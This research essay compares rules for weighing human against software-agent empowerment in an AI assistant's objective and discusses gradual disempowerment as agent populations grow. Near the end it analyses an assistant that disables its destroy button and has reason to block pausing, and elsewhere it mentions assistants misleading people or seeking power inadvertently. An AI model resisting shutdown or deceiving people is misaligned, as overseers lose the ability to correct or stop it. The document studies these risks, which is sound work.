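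Let $H$ be the score for people and $S$ the score for software. Under a humans-only rule, the assistant maximizes $H$ alone. Under a tie-break rule, it maximizes $H$ and uses $S$ only to break ties. Under a floor rule, it maximizes $H+S$ among actions that keep $H$ at or above a chosen level. Under a lower-score rule, it maximizes $\min(H, S)$.

Suppose the ten people in an office have 30 bits of empowerment in total and their software has 50. The assistant can reorganize the office's systems in five ways.

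| Option | People | Software | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 bits | 50 bits | Humans only or lower score (tied with B) |
| B | 34 bits | 60 bits | Tie-break; humans only or lower score (tied with A) |
| C | 33.9 bits | 500 bits | None |
| D | 30 bits | 2,000 bits | Floor of 30 bits |
| E | 20 bits | 5,000 bits | Plain sum without tiers |

Heitzig and Potham use the humans-only rule. Their assistant would still help software when that helps people, for example by repairing a program that runs someone's errands. But it would have no reason to protect a program that nobody relies on. Such a program is in the same position as the bystander in the grid experiments by Yang and colleagues. In one layout they illustrate, the user had less empowerment when the assistant scored both the user and the bystander than when it served the user alone, but still more than when it acted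 at random.

Exact ties are rare, so a strict tie-break rule behaves almost like the humans-only rule. In the example, it rejects option C, which would increase software agents' empowerment by another 440 bits but reduce people's by a tenth of a bit. Salge and Polani objected to strict priority orders for this reason.

A designer can soften the rule by treating near-ties as ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents by trial and error to maximize one reward first and a second reward only where the first leaves a choice. Their algorithm ignores differences smaller than a tolerance $\tau$. They prove that it learns a strict priority order if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, though a designer usually can't know that difference in advance. With a larger tolerance, the top-priority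 score can end up below its best possible value by as much as

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\tau$ is 0.1 bits and $\gamma$ is 0.99, people could lose 10 bits from their discounted total.

People's undiscounted loss of empowerment could be much larger. An action that permanently lowers their empowerment by 0.001 bits reduces their discounted total by only 0.1 bits, so it counts as a tie. If such an action helped software at every step, the assistant could take it every time, and people would have lost 10 bits after 10,000 steps.

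The designer can also imitate a tie-break rule within a single sum by giving the human term a very large weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines five scores for an AI system's own conduct in this way. In order of priority, they are deference to humans, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a task reward with a fixed upper bound.

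The weight on human empowerment also depends on the upper bound for software. Suppose the smallest human loss that should take priority over software's gains is 0.01 bits, and a program could gain at most 2,000 bits. The human weight must then exceed 200,000. With 1,000 such programs, it must exceed 200 million. If the number of programs can grow without limit, no fixed weight is enough unless the designer also caps software's total empowerment.

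### Heitzig and Potham's floor

Heitzig and Potham describe a floor on human power that an AI system could respect while helping whoever it works for. A designer could use the same floor for an assistant that also raises software's score. In state $s$, the assistant may take action $a_r$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim s,\,a_r,\,\pi_{\mathcal{H}}}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

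On the left side, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states $s'$ that could follow the action, given the assistant's model of how people behave, $\pi_{\mathcal{H}}$. $L(s')$ is people's long-term power from $s'$ onward. In the simplest version of the measure, $2^{-L}$ is the expected shortfall in people's power, summed over all future steps with later ones discounted.

The right side describes a future in which nothing changes. $P(s)$ is the group power score for people today, and $2^{-\eta P(s)}$ is today's total shortfall raised to the power $\eta$. Dividing by $1-\gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's discount factor, gives the discounted total if that shortfall continued forever. Because of the minus signs, a smaller shortfall counts as better. So people's expected long-term power after the action must be no worse than if they kept today's level.

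For example, if ten people have 3 bits each, $\xi = \eta = 1$, and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, then today's shortfall is 1.25, so the limit on the future total is $1.25/0.1 = 12.5$.

| Each person's power after the action | Future shortfall | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits for good | 12.5 | Yes |
| 2 bits for one step, then 4 for good | 8.1 | Yes |
| 4 bits for five steps, then 1 for good | 32.1 | No |
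| 4 bits for 26 steps, then 0 for good | 12.3 | Yes |

The rule allows a temporary loss that leads to a lasting gain, and blocks a temporary gain that leads to a lasting loss. But because it discounts the future, it also allows the last action, after which people eventually lose everything. With a discount factor of 0.99, the earliest collapse the rule allows would come at 270 steps instead of 26.

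Checking the rule again at each step doesn't help if the first action has made the collapse unavoidable. One step later, everyone has 4 bits, so the limit is 6.25. The expected future shortfall has risen to 13.0, so every available action breaks the rule.

Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints of this kind, such as requiring long-term human power never to decrease or never to fall below its starting value, may be impossible to satisfy. A flood or a recession can reduce people's power whatever the assistant does. The designer therefore needs a fallback, such as choosing the action with the smallest loss. A tie-break rule doesn't need one, because some available action is always at least as good for people as any other. Skalse and colleagues likewise note that their method doesn't require the designer to know in advance how much safety is attainable.

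Learning to respect a floor can also be difficult. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a common method, which learns a value for each action and applies thresholds to those values, performs very poorly in most cases. The values depend on both the current state and what has already happened. Methods that adjust the agent's policy directly avoid this problem.

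### Who gets the gains above the floor

Heitzig and Potham's floor changes with people's power at the moment of the decision. If everyone rises to 4 bits, the assistant must then preserve 4. If a flood cuts everyone to 2 bits, the assistant only has to preserve 2, even if it could restore the third bit. A floor fixed at the starting level would require the assistant to restore lost power where possible, but wouldn't require it to preserve gains above that level.

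Neither version of the floor guarantees people a share of later gains. Suppose that each year the assistant can give either 1 bit to each of ten people or 100 bits to software. It chooses software every time, because that raises the sum more and leaving people at 3 bits each still satisfies the floor. After 20 years, software has gained 2,000 bits and people have gained none. The moving floor hasn't risen because people's power hasn't.

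A designer could make the floor rise on a schedule, but a person's own capacity to make choices has limits. If someone starts with 3 bits and can never have more than 20, a floor that rises by 5% a year becomes impossible to meet after 39 years. The designer could instead require that people receive part of each gain, at least until they approach those limits.

### What happens as software multiplies

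Suppose the office has ten programs with 10 bits each, and someone starts 1,000 more that can't yet influence anything. Under the humans-only rule, the new programs don't affect the score. Under the tie-break rule, they affect only choices between actions that are equally good for people. Under the floor rule, they can't justify pushing people below the floor, but they can outweigh people in every decision that keeps people above it.

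The lower-score rule may seem the most even-handed, since a high score for one group can't offset a low score for the other. Its effect depends on how the designer scores each group. The table compares total bits with two versions of Heitzig and Potham's formula, using $\xi = 1$.

| Score for each group | Ten people with 3 bits | Ten programs with 10 bits | Software after 1,000 programs with 0 bits join |
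|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Formula with averaged shortfalls | 3 | 10 | 0.014 |
| Formula with added shortfalls | −0.32 | 6.68 | −9.97 |

When a tier's score is based on the sum of its members' shortfalls, each weak newcomer lowers the software score. The assistant works for people while they have the lower score, but the newcomers push the software score below theirs, and software then gets all of the assistant's effort.

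The assistant would take away all the people's power if that helped the programs even slightly. With 0 bits each, the ten people would score −3.32, still above the programs' −9.97. Their loss wouldn't affect the objective until each new program had about 6.6 bits.

Programs that never gain power can permanently keep the human group's score from affecting the objective. If the software group includes just 11 payroll scripts that always have 0 bits of empowerment, its score can never exceed −3.46. The ten people can't score that low, so nothing that happens to them will affect the objective.

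Averaging the shortfalls limits how much people lose. The assistant still switches to helping software when weak new agents arrive, but if it reduced people's average score below software's, it would have to help people again. If the groups are scored by total bits instead, the assistant keeps helping people even after those agents arrive.

Scoring each group by its total bits causes the opposite problem when there are many people. If 1,000 people have 3 bits each and the only program has 20, the assistant helps the program until the program has 3,000 bits, as many as all the people combined. The lower-score rule treats the two groups as equals regardless of size, so a designer who wants to protect people has little reason to choose it.

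### Where the boundary lies

The tiers protect people only if software's abilities stay out of the human score. Suppose a manager runs 100 agents, and each can bring about 1,024 distinguishable results (10 bits). If the designer counts everything the agents could do as the manager's own power, this adds 1,000 bits to the human tier. Simply adding up the scores in that tier could then favor whoever owns the most agents.

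The designer can avoid this by measuring only the influence of the manager's own decisions. If the manager can give the group one of eight instructions, each with a different result, the manager has 3 bits of empowerment, however much the agents could do by themselves. Heitzig and Potham's measure has a similar effect because it compares what would happen if the person had different goals, so agents that would do the same thing whatever the manager wanted give the manager no extra choice.

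A company run mostly by software raises the same issue on a larger scale. Suppose three directors each make one yes-or-no decision a month while the company's programs make a million. The directors' decisions contribute at most 3 bits, but if the designer treats the company as a person, the human tier gains up to a million bits. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could score the collective power of every group of people. Ten people form 1,023 such groups, so if the designer credited a program's abilities to every group that owned a share in it, those abilities could be counted many times in the human tier.

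People may also make decisions in name only. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI systems can't yet stand for election, so they advise human politicians who all but promise to rubber-stamp whatever the AI recommends. Such a politician gets full credit under channel capacity, because they could refuse the advice. They also get credit under effective empowerment, because they approve some bills and reject others, and their signature determines which become law.

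To detect the AI's control, the designer must measure how much the signature reveals about the outcome to someone who already knows the advice:

$$I(\text{signature};\, \text{outcome} \mid \text{advice}).$$

If the politician always follows the advice, this is 0 bits. A low value doesn't prove the politician has lost control, since they may choose to follow good advice and still be able to reject bad advice. The designer would need to test whether they can recognize bad advice and reject it.

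If the assistant accepted every program's claim to represent a person, an owner could move 1,000 programs into the human tier by listing a customer for each one. To prevent this, the assistant could count each person once, however many programs claim to represent them. It would also need evidence that the person can instruct or dismiss the program, since being listed as a customer doesn't prove either.

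### Whether separate tiers are fair

A boundary that stops software from outvoting people could be unjust if some of the software had moral claims of its own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that machine minds whose interests matter in their own right could get far more well-being from resources than people do. For example, if the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that would be a strong reason to favor the digital minds when energy is scarce.

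Digital minds could also multiply quickly. If everyone received an equal basic income, a growing digital population could reduce each payment below what a human needs to survive. Under majority rule, digital minds could take control of taxes and property rights. Favoring humans to prevent this would mean treating beings of equal moral status unequally, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

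One proposal is to test any arrangement against two principles: if two beings have the same abilities and conscious experience, it shouldn't matter what they are made of, and it shouldn't matter how they came into existence. By these principles, a perfect emulation of a human brain belongs in the same tier as a human being.

The principles don't require one vote for every copy, however. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, societies would stop them from winning elections by paying for the most clones, perhaps by making the creator share their own voting power with the copies. Since people could accept this rule for themselves, applying it to digital minds would not be special treatment. A similar rule in a shared empowerment objective would give a program and all its copies a single combined weight.

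Sharing a vote addresses the problem of many minds, but not that of a single mind that benefits far more from resources than a person does. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not distinguishing these two cases. A designer has to distinguish them because a single powerful mind would still require a cap, a normalized score or a separate tier.

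In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) extend the fairness objection to systems that may have no feelings. They follow the philosopher John Rawls in basing personhood on two abilities, a sense of justice and a conception of what makes a life good, and argue that a machine could have both without being conscious. They don't think current systems have these abilities. They argue that ranking persons by how sentient they are would create a caste system. A similar objection would apply to a rule that ranked a program with both abilities below every human.

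Yet Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject giving artificial persons exactly the same terms as people. "One person, one vote" depends on persons being easy to count, and it isn't obvious how many persons a system is if it can copy itself and merge the copies. One possibility they raise is separate but linked principles of justice for the two groups. So separate treatment may be defensible, but a permanent rule that software counts only when people are indifferent would need a stronger justification.

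Shulman and Bostrom defend some human privileges as a practical compromise. They compare giving all resources to people, giving all to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and people 0.01%. The last division would be almost ideal by utilitarian standards, and it might also be more than 90% as good for people as having everything, if digital minds made the world vastly richer. If total resources grew a millionfold, people's 0.01% would be 100 times today's total, whereas a floor fixed at today's level would guarantee them no increase.

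To keep such a compromise stable, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, objects to designing persons this way. He argues that a person with proper self-respect will not always put other people's goals above their own interests, so a designer who guarantees deference denies the AI person that self-respect. On this view, an AI person's agreement to a lower tier doesn't make the arrangement fair.

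Those who put human control first can reply that most software has no such claims today. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now, but says that what gives a system welfare or rights is controversial. A payroll script's empowerment in bits measures its influence on the world, not whether anything can go well or badly for it. Even a program with real interests might benefit more from protection against deletion than from a thousand new commands, so leaving its bits out of the score doesn't settle how people should treat it.

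*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests giving digital people some legal rights, such as owning property, making contracts and suing for harm. It also warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. A designer could respond by limiting what the assistant may do to digital people while leaving their empowerment out of its objective. They would then have some protection without taking up most of the assistant's effort as they multiplied.

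*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) recommends delaying the creation of AI systems that might have moral claims until developers can align them without wronging them. Delay would keep a humans-only upper tier from excluding anyone with such claims, but it depends on developers recognizing these systems before they build them. If developers build them anyway, people who still hold power can later move them into the upper tier, whereas people who have already lost power may be unable to undo a decision to count software equally. This is a reason to put people first for now, although those who benefit from the boundary would also decide when to change it.

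## Whether effective power still drifts as AI populations grow

A designer can give software agents zero weight in the shared objective and still end up with them making most of the decisions. The weights determine which outcomes the assistant prefers, but effective power depends on who can act, who understands the results and who controls resources. Companies change all three when they buy chips and start more agents, whatever the assistant's objective is.

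### When the assistant gains more than people do

Heitzig and Potham call one version of this problem inadvertent power seeking. For example, an assistant might do research for people that produces findings only the assistant can use.

Suppose each finding adds 1 bit to the power of anyone who can use it. The assistant makes ten findings a year, and people can use one of them. If a person and the assistant both start with 10 bits, after five years the person has 15 and the assistant has 60. Human power has risen every year, and an objective that counts only people's power is not reduced by the gap. An assistant maximizing that objective would turn down research that people fully understood if it gave both sides 0.8 bits a year, because people would gain 0.2 bits less.

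The designer could penalize the assistant for having more empowerment than people by subtracting $\lambda$ for every bit of the gap. In this example, the assistant switches to the shared research once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.022. But with that penalty it would also abandon a project that gave people 3 bits and itself 150, even if the alternative gave people nothing.

Even while people's power is rising, the gap between their power and the assistant's becomes a problem if the assistant starts acting on the same things they do, as with the heating program in the shared office. If the gap is large, people's power then depends on what the assistant does next.

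### How quickly equal votes shift to software

Normalization gives a fast program no more votes than a slow one, but every new agent adds a vote. Suppose software starts with 1 vote for every 100 human votes, the human population stays the same, and the number of agents grows by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years, software's share of the votes is

$$\frac{g^t}{100+g^t}.$$

A possible value for $g$ comes from the research group Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, in which Li estimated how much the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports a slower rate, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

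| Years | Software's share at 4.6-fold growth | Software's share at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 4 | 82% | 28% |
| 5 | 95% | 49% |

Neither rate measures growth in the number of agents. The index behind the 4.6-fold figure compares chips by their memory, computing speed and the connections between them (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Some of that capacity may be idle, and more demanding models use more of it per agent. Growth could also slow, as it did for the computing power of new chips, which Josh You reports surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. If growth were 4.6-fold in the first year and 2.5-fold in each later year, software would have 64% of the votes after five years instead of 95%.

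The starting ratio is realistic for the near future. With about 8.3 billion people, 1 software vote per 100 human votes would mean 83 million agents, which is within Epoch AI's estimate for the most capable models on hardware produced through 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents if owners instead ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Software would then start with 23 votes per 100 human votes, and at 4.6-fold growth it would have a majority within a year. An owner could therefore gain many votes by switching to a smaller model, without buying more chips.

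Votes are also a poor measure of how much work software does. Li and Bye calculate that the agents on the most capable models, if they ran nonstop, would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With one vote each, the agents would have at most about 2% of the world's votes. Li and Bye add that demand may not keep up, which would leave surplus agents idle.

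Taking away software's votes wouldn't stop this growth. Suppose an office's programs take 100 actions a day, and an employee can check that many. If the number of actions grows 4.6-fold a year, the employee can check about 1% of them after three years and 0.05% after five. Random checks would still reveal common faults. If 3% of actions were faulty, a random sample of 100 would include a faulty one 95% of the time, however many actions there were. But if one action in 10,000 did serious harm, the programs would take about 21 harmful actions a day after five years, and the employee would have a 1% chance each day of finding any.

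### Losing influence without a hostile act

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things people want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

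In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labor. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because they work. If AI systems do the work instead, less money goes to workers, and their preferences have less effect on what companies produce. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits also has less reason to represent its citizens.

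This outcome can occur without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI systems decide faster. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the next handover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For example, citizens might use the government to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that money to influence the government.

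Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An objective that counts only human power could fail to reflect relative disempowerment, though it would reflect the absolute kind.

Growth can turn relative losses into absolute ones when something is in fixed supply. Suppose people spend $100 for every $1 that software directs. Over five years, people's spending doubles while software's grows 4.6-fold each year, so people end up spending $200 for every $2,060 that software directs. If everyone spends the same fraction on land, people's share of the land falls from 99% to 9%. If people's options are proportional to what they can buy, they gain 1 bit for goods whose prices haven't changed, because they can afford twice as much, but lose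 about 3.5 bits for land.

An assistant that served all of humanity might notice such a loss, but most assistants will serve someone in particular. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for other employees to organize their work. Thousands of assistants could each raise their own user's score this way while people's options shrank overall.

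The sharpest criticism comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička points out that people interpret new technologies and organize for or against them, so a trend may slow, reverse or split into different paths in different countries.

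Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Jedlička's criticism still exposes a gap, because that answer doesn't show that the pressure would be stronger than the opposition. But Jedlička uses history to illustrate possible reactions, not to measure their strength, and expects that the reaction itself could bring major social conflict. Timing probably matters a great deal, because a strike is much less of a threat to a company once it has replaced its workers.

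Yang and colleagues can't settle this with their grid experiments either, because their simulated bystander never learns to resist the assistant. They acknowledge that real people may change their behavior after repeated losses.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies situational disempowerment in the real-world use of language models. Deferring to an AI system doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. Situational disempowerment concerns an earlier stage than the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the paper suggests a link between the two. Before people compete with autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams express different values from teams of people alone, but win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while people still nominally do it.

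### How delegation can add to human power

More software agents could also increase human power. An agent that reliably follows instructions is in effect part of its owner's action channel. In the earlier errand example, the agent could bring about 1,024 results, but the person could request only four. If the person could request any of the 1,024, their empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 10. With ten such agents working on independent tasks, it would rise to 100 bits.

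This growth has a limit because giving instructions takes time. The person who picks one of ten menu items every minute conveys at most 199 bits an hour, enough to direct about 20 agents that each need a 10-bit instruction every hour. If the person starts with one agent and the number grows 4.6-fold a year, they reach the limit in about two years. Agents added after that can still increase software's empowerment, but not the person's.

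Effective power could keep rising after that. A request to cure a disease contains the same few bits whether or not any agent can carry it out, but it gives a person much more effective power if an agent can. Counting bits therefore understates the case for delegation. People also seem to care about such gains. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) connects how people use AI with how much agency they feel it gives them, though people can feel in control when they are not.

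Obedient software also increases its owner's power first. If a few people own most of the agents, total human power can rise while most people gain nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, and notes that such a number doesn't determine how influence is distributed among people.

### When the human score is too high

Delegation adds to a person's power if the agents obey and the person understands the choices and can take the work back. If the assistant assumes these conditions hold without checking, it may give a high power score to someone who has little control.

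Suppose an agent is meant to produce a different result for each of 1,024 instructions, but follows them only half the time and otherwise produces one of the other results at random. The person then has about 4 bits of empowerment, while an assistant that assumes perfect obedience would calculate 10 bits. If the agent follows instructions only a tenth of the time, the person has about half a bit.

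Consistent disobedience is harder to detect. If a trading program always buys when its owner says "sell" and sells when they say "buy", the owner still has 1 bit of empowerment, because each trade reveals the instruction. An owner who didn't know about the reversal would score lower on Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is based on what people can attain when they want it. Heitzig and Potham also expect their assistant to make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

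A person may also have many options without understanding them. Suppose an investor can request any of 1,024 plans but can distinguish only eight kinds, with 128 plans of each kind. The investor's capacity is 10 bits, but only 3 bits of that is control over differences they understand. If software increases the number of plans to about a million, capacity rises to about 20 bits while the control they understand stays at 3 bits.

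Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for human mistakes, but it depends on the assistant's model of human behavior. They warn that training could lead to "wishful thinking" by producing convenient but inaccurate models. The assistant might learn to assume that people understand every plan it offers. It might also deliberately mislead people about one another's behavior if this helped them coordinate. To address this, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the difference between what people believe about others and what the assistant's model predicts.

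The ability to withdraw delegation may be the hardest condition to preserve. Heitzig and Potham analyze an assistant with a pause button and a destroy button, whose user has more power with its help than without it. In most cases, the assistant disables the destroy button, because its destruction would make the user's loss of power permanent. It leaves the pause button working unless the user is too likely to press one of the buttons or would lose too much power during a pause. An assistant that contributes more to someone's power may therefore have more reason to prevent them from pausing it.

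A designer can check for dependence by measuring people's power with and without software's help. Suppose a person has 10 bits of power with help and 6 without. If their skills fade because they no longer practice, they might eventually have only 2 bits without help, but their ordinary score, which includes the help, would still be 10.

This loss shows up in the person's expected score once the assistant plans for failure. If the assistant assumes a 10% chance that the software will be unavailable, the expected score drops from 9.6 bits to 9.2. With the diminishing weight that Heitzig and Potham use, and $\xi = 1$, the expected shortfall is more than ten times as large, which gives the assistant a much stronger reason to preserve the person's skills.

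*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic way to restore it. By this definition, people who depend on software every day are not permanently disempowered if they could still replace it. They may be if they can no longer understand or reverse any of the decisions they sign, even if they keep their formal authority.

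### Faster agents, more copies and growth over time

The table's comparison of the rules assumes that the assistant measures empowerment accurately and can tell people from software. Growth over time means that software agents keep increasing in number and ability.

| Rule | Faster agents | More copies | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Software can take everything if its actions leave lasting records, but gains little if they cancel out | Software gains with each copy that has independent influence | People's share of the assistant's help shrinks as agents and channels multiply |
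| Normalization, one vote per agent | Speed adds no votes if the denominators are up to date | Each copy adds a vote | Software has 49% of the votes after three years of 4.6-fold growth from 1 per 100 |
| Normalization, one vote per owner | Speed adds no votes if the denominators are up to date | Copies add no votes unless the owner uses several names | Votes stay stable unless the number of owners grows, but software's effective power can still rise |
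| Diminishing weight | Powerful programs have almost no claim on the assistant | Weak copies can outweigh people | Each wave of weak new agents takes priority over people who already have more power |
| Cap on the score | Speed adds nothing above the cap, but the assistant ignores any further power | Copies get around a cap per agent, but not a cap on all software | A group cap limits software's claim on the assistant, but not what software can do |
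| Cap on actions | The cap limits what each agent can do | Copies get around a limit per agent, but not a limit on total use | The cap works if it covers every route and the assistant can't lift it, but it also restricts the people whom software serves |
| Tiers, humans only or software as a tie-break | Speed gives software no claim against people | Copies give software no claim against people | People keep priority in the score, but software's effective power can outgrow theirs |
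| Tiers, with a floor for people | People keep the floor, but software can get all the gains above it | Copies strengthen software's claim above the floor | People can stay at the floor while software gains everything else |
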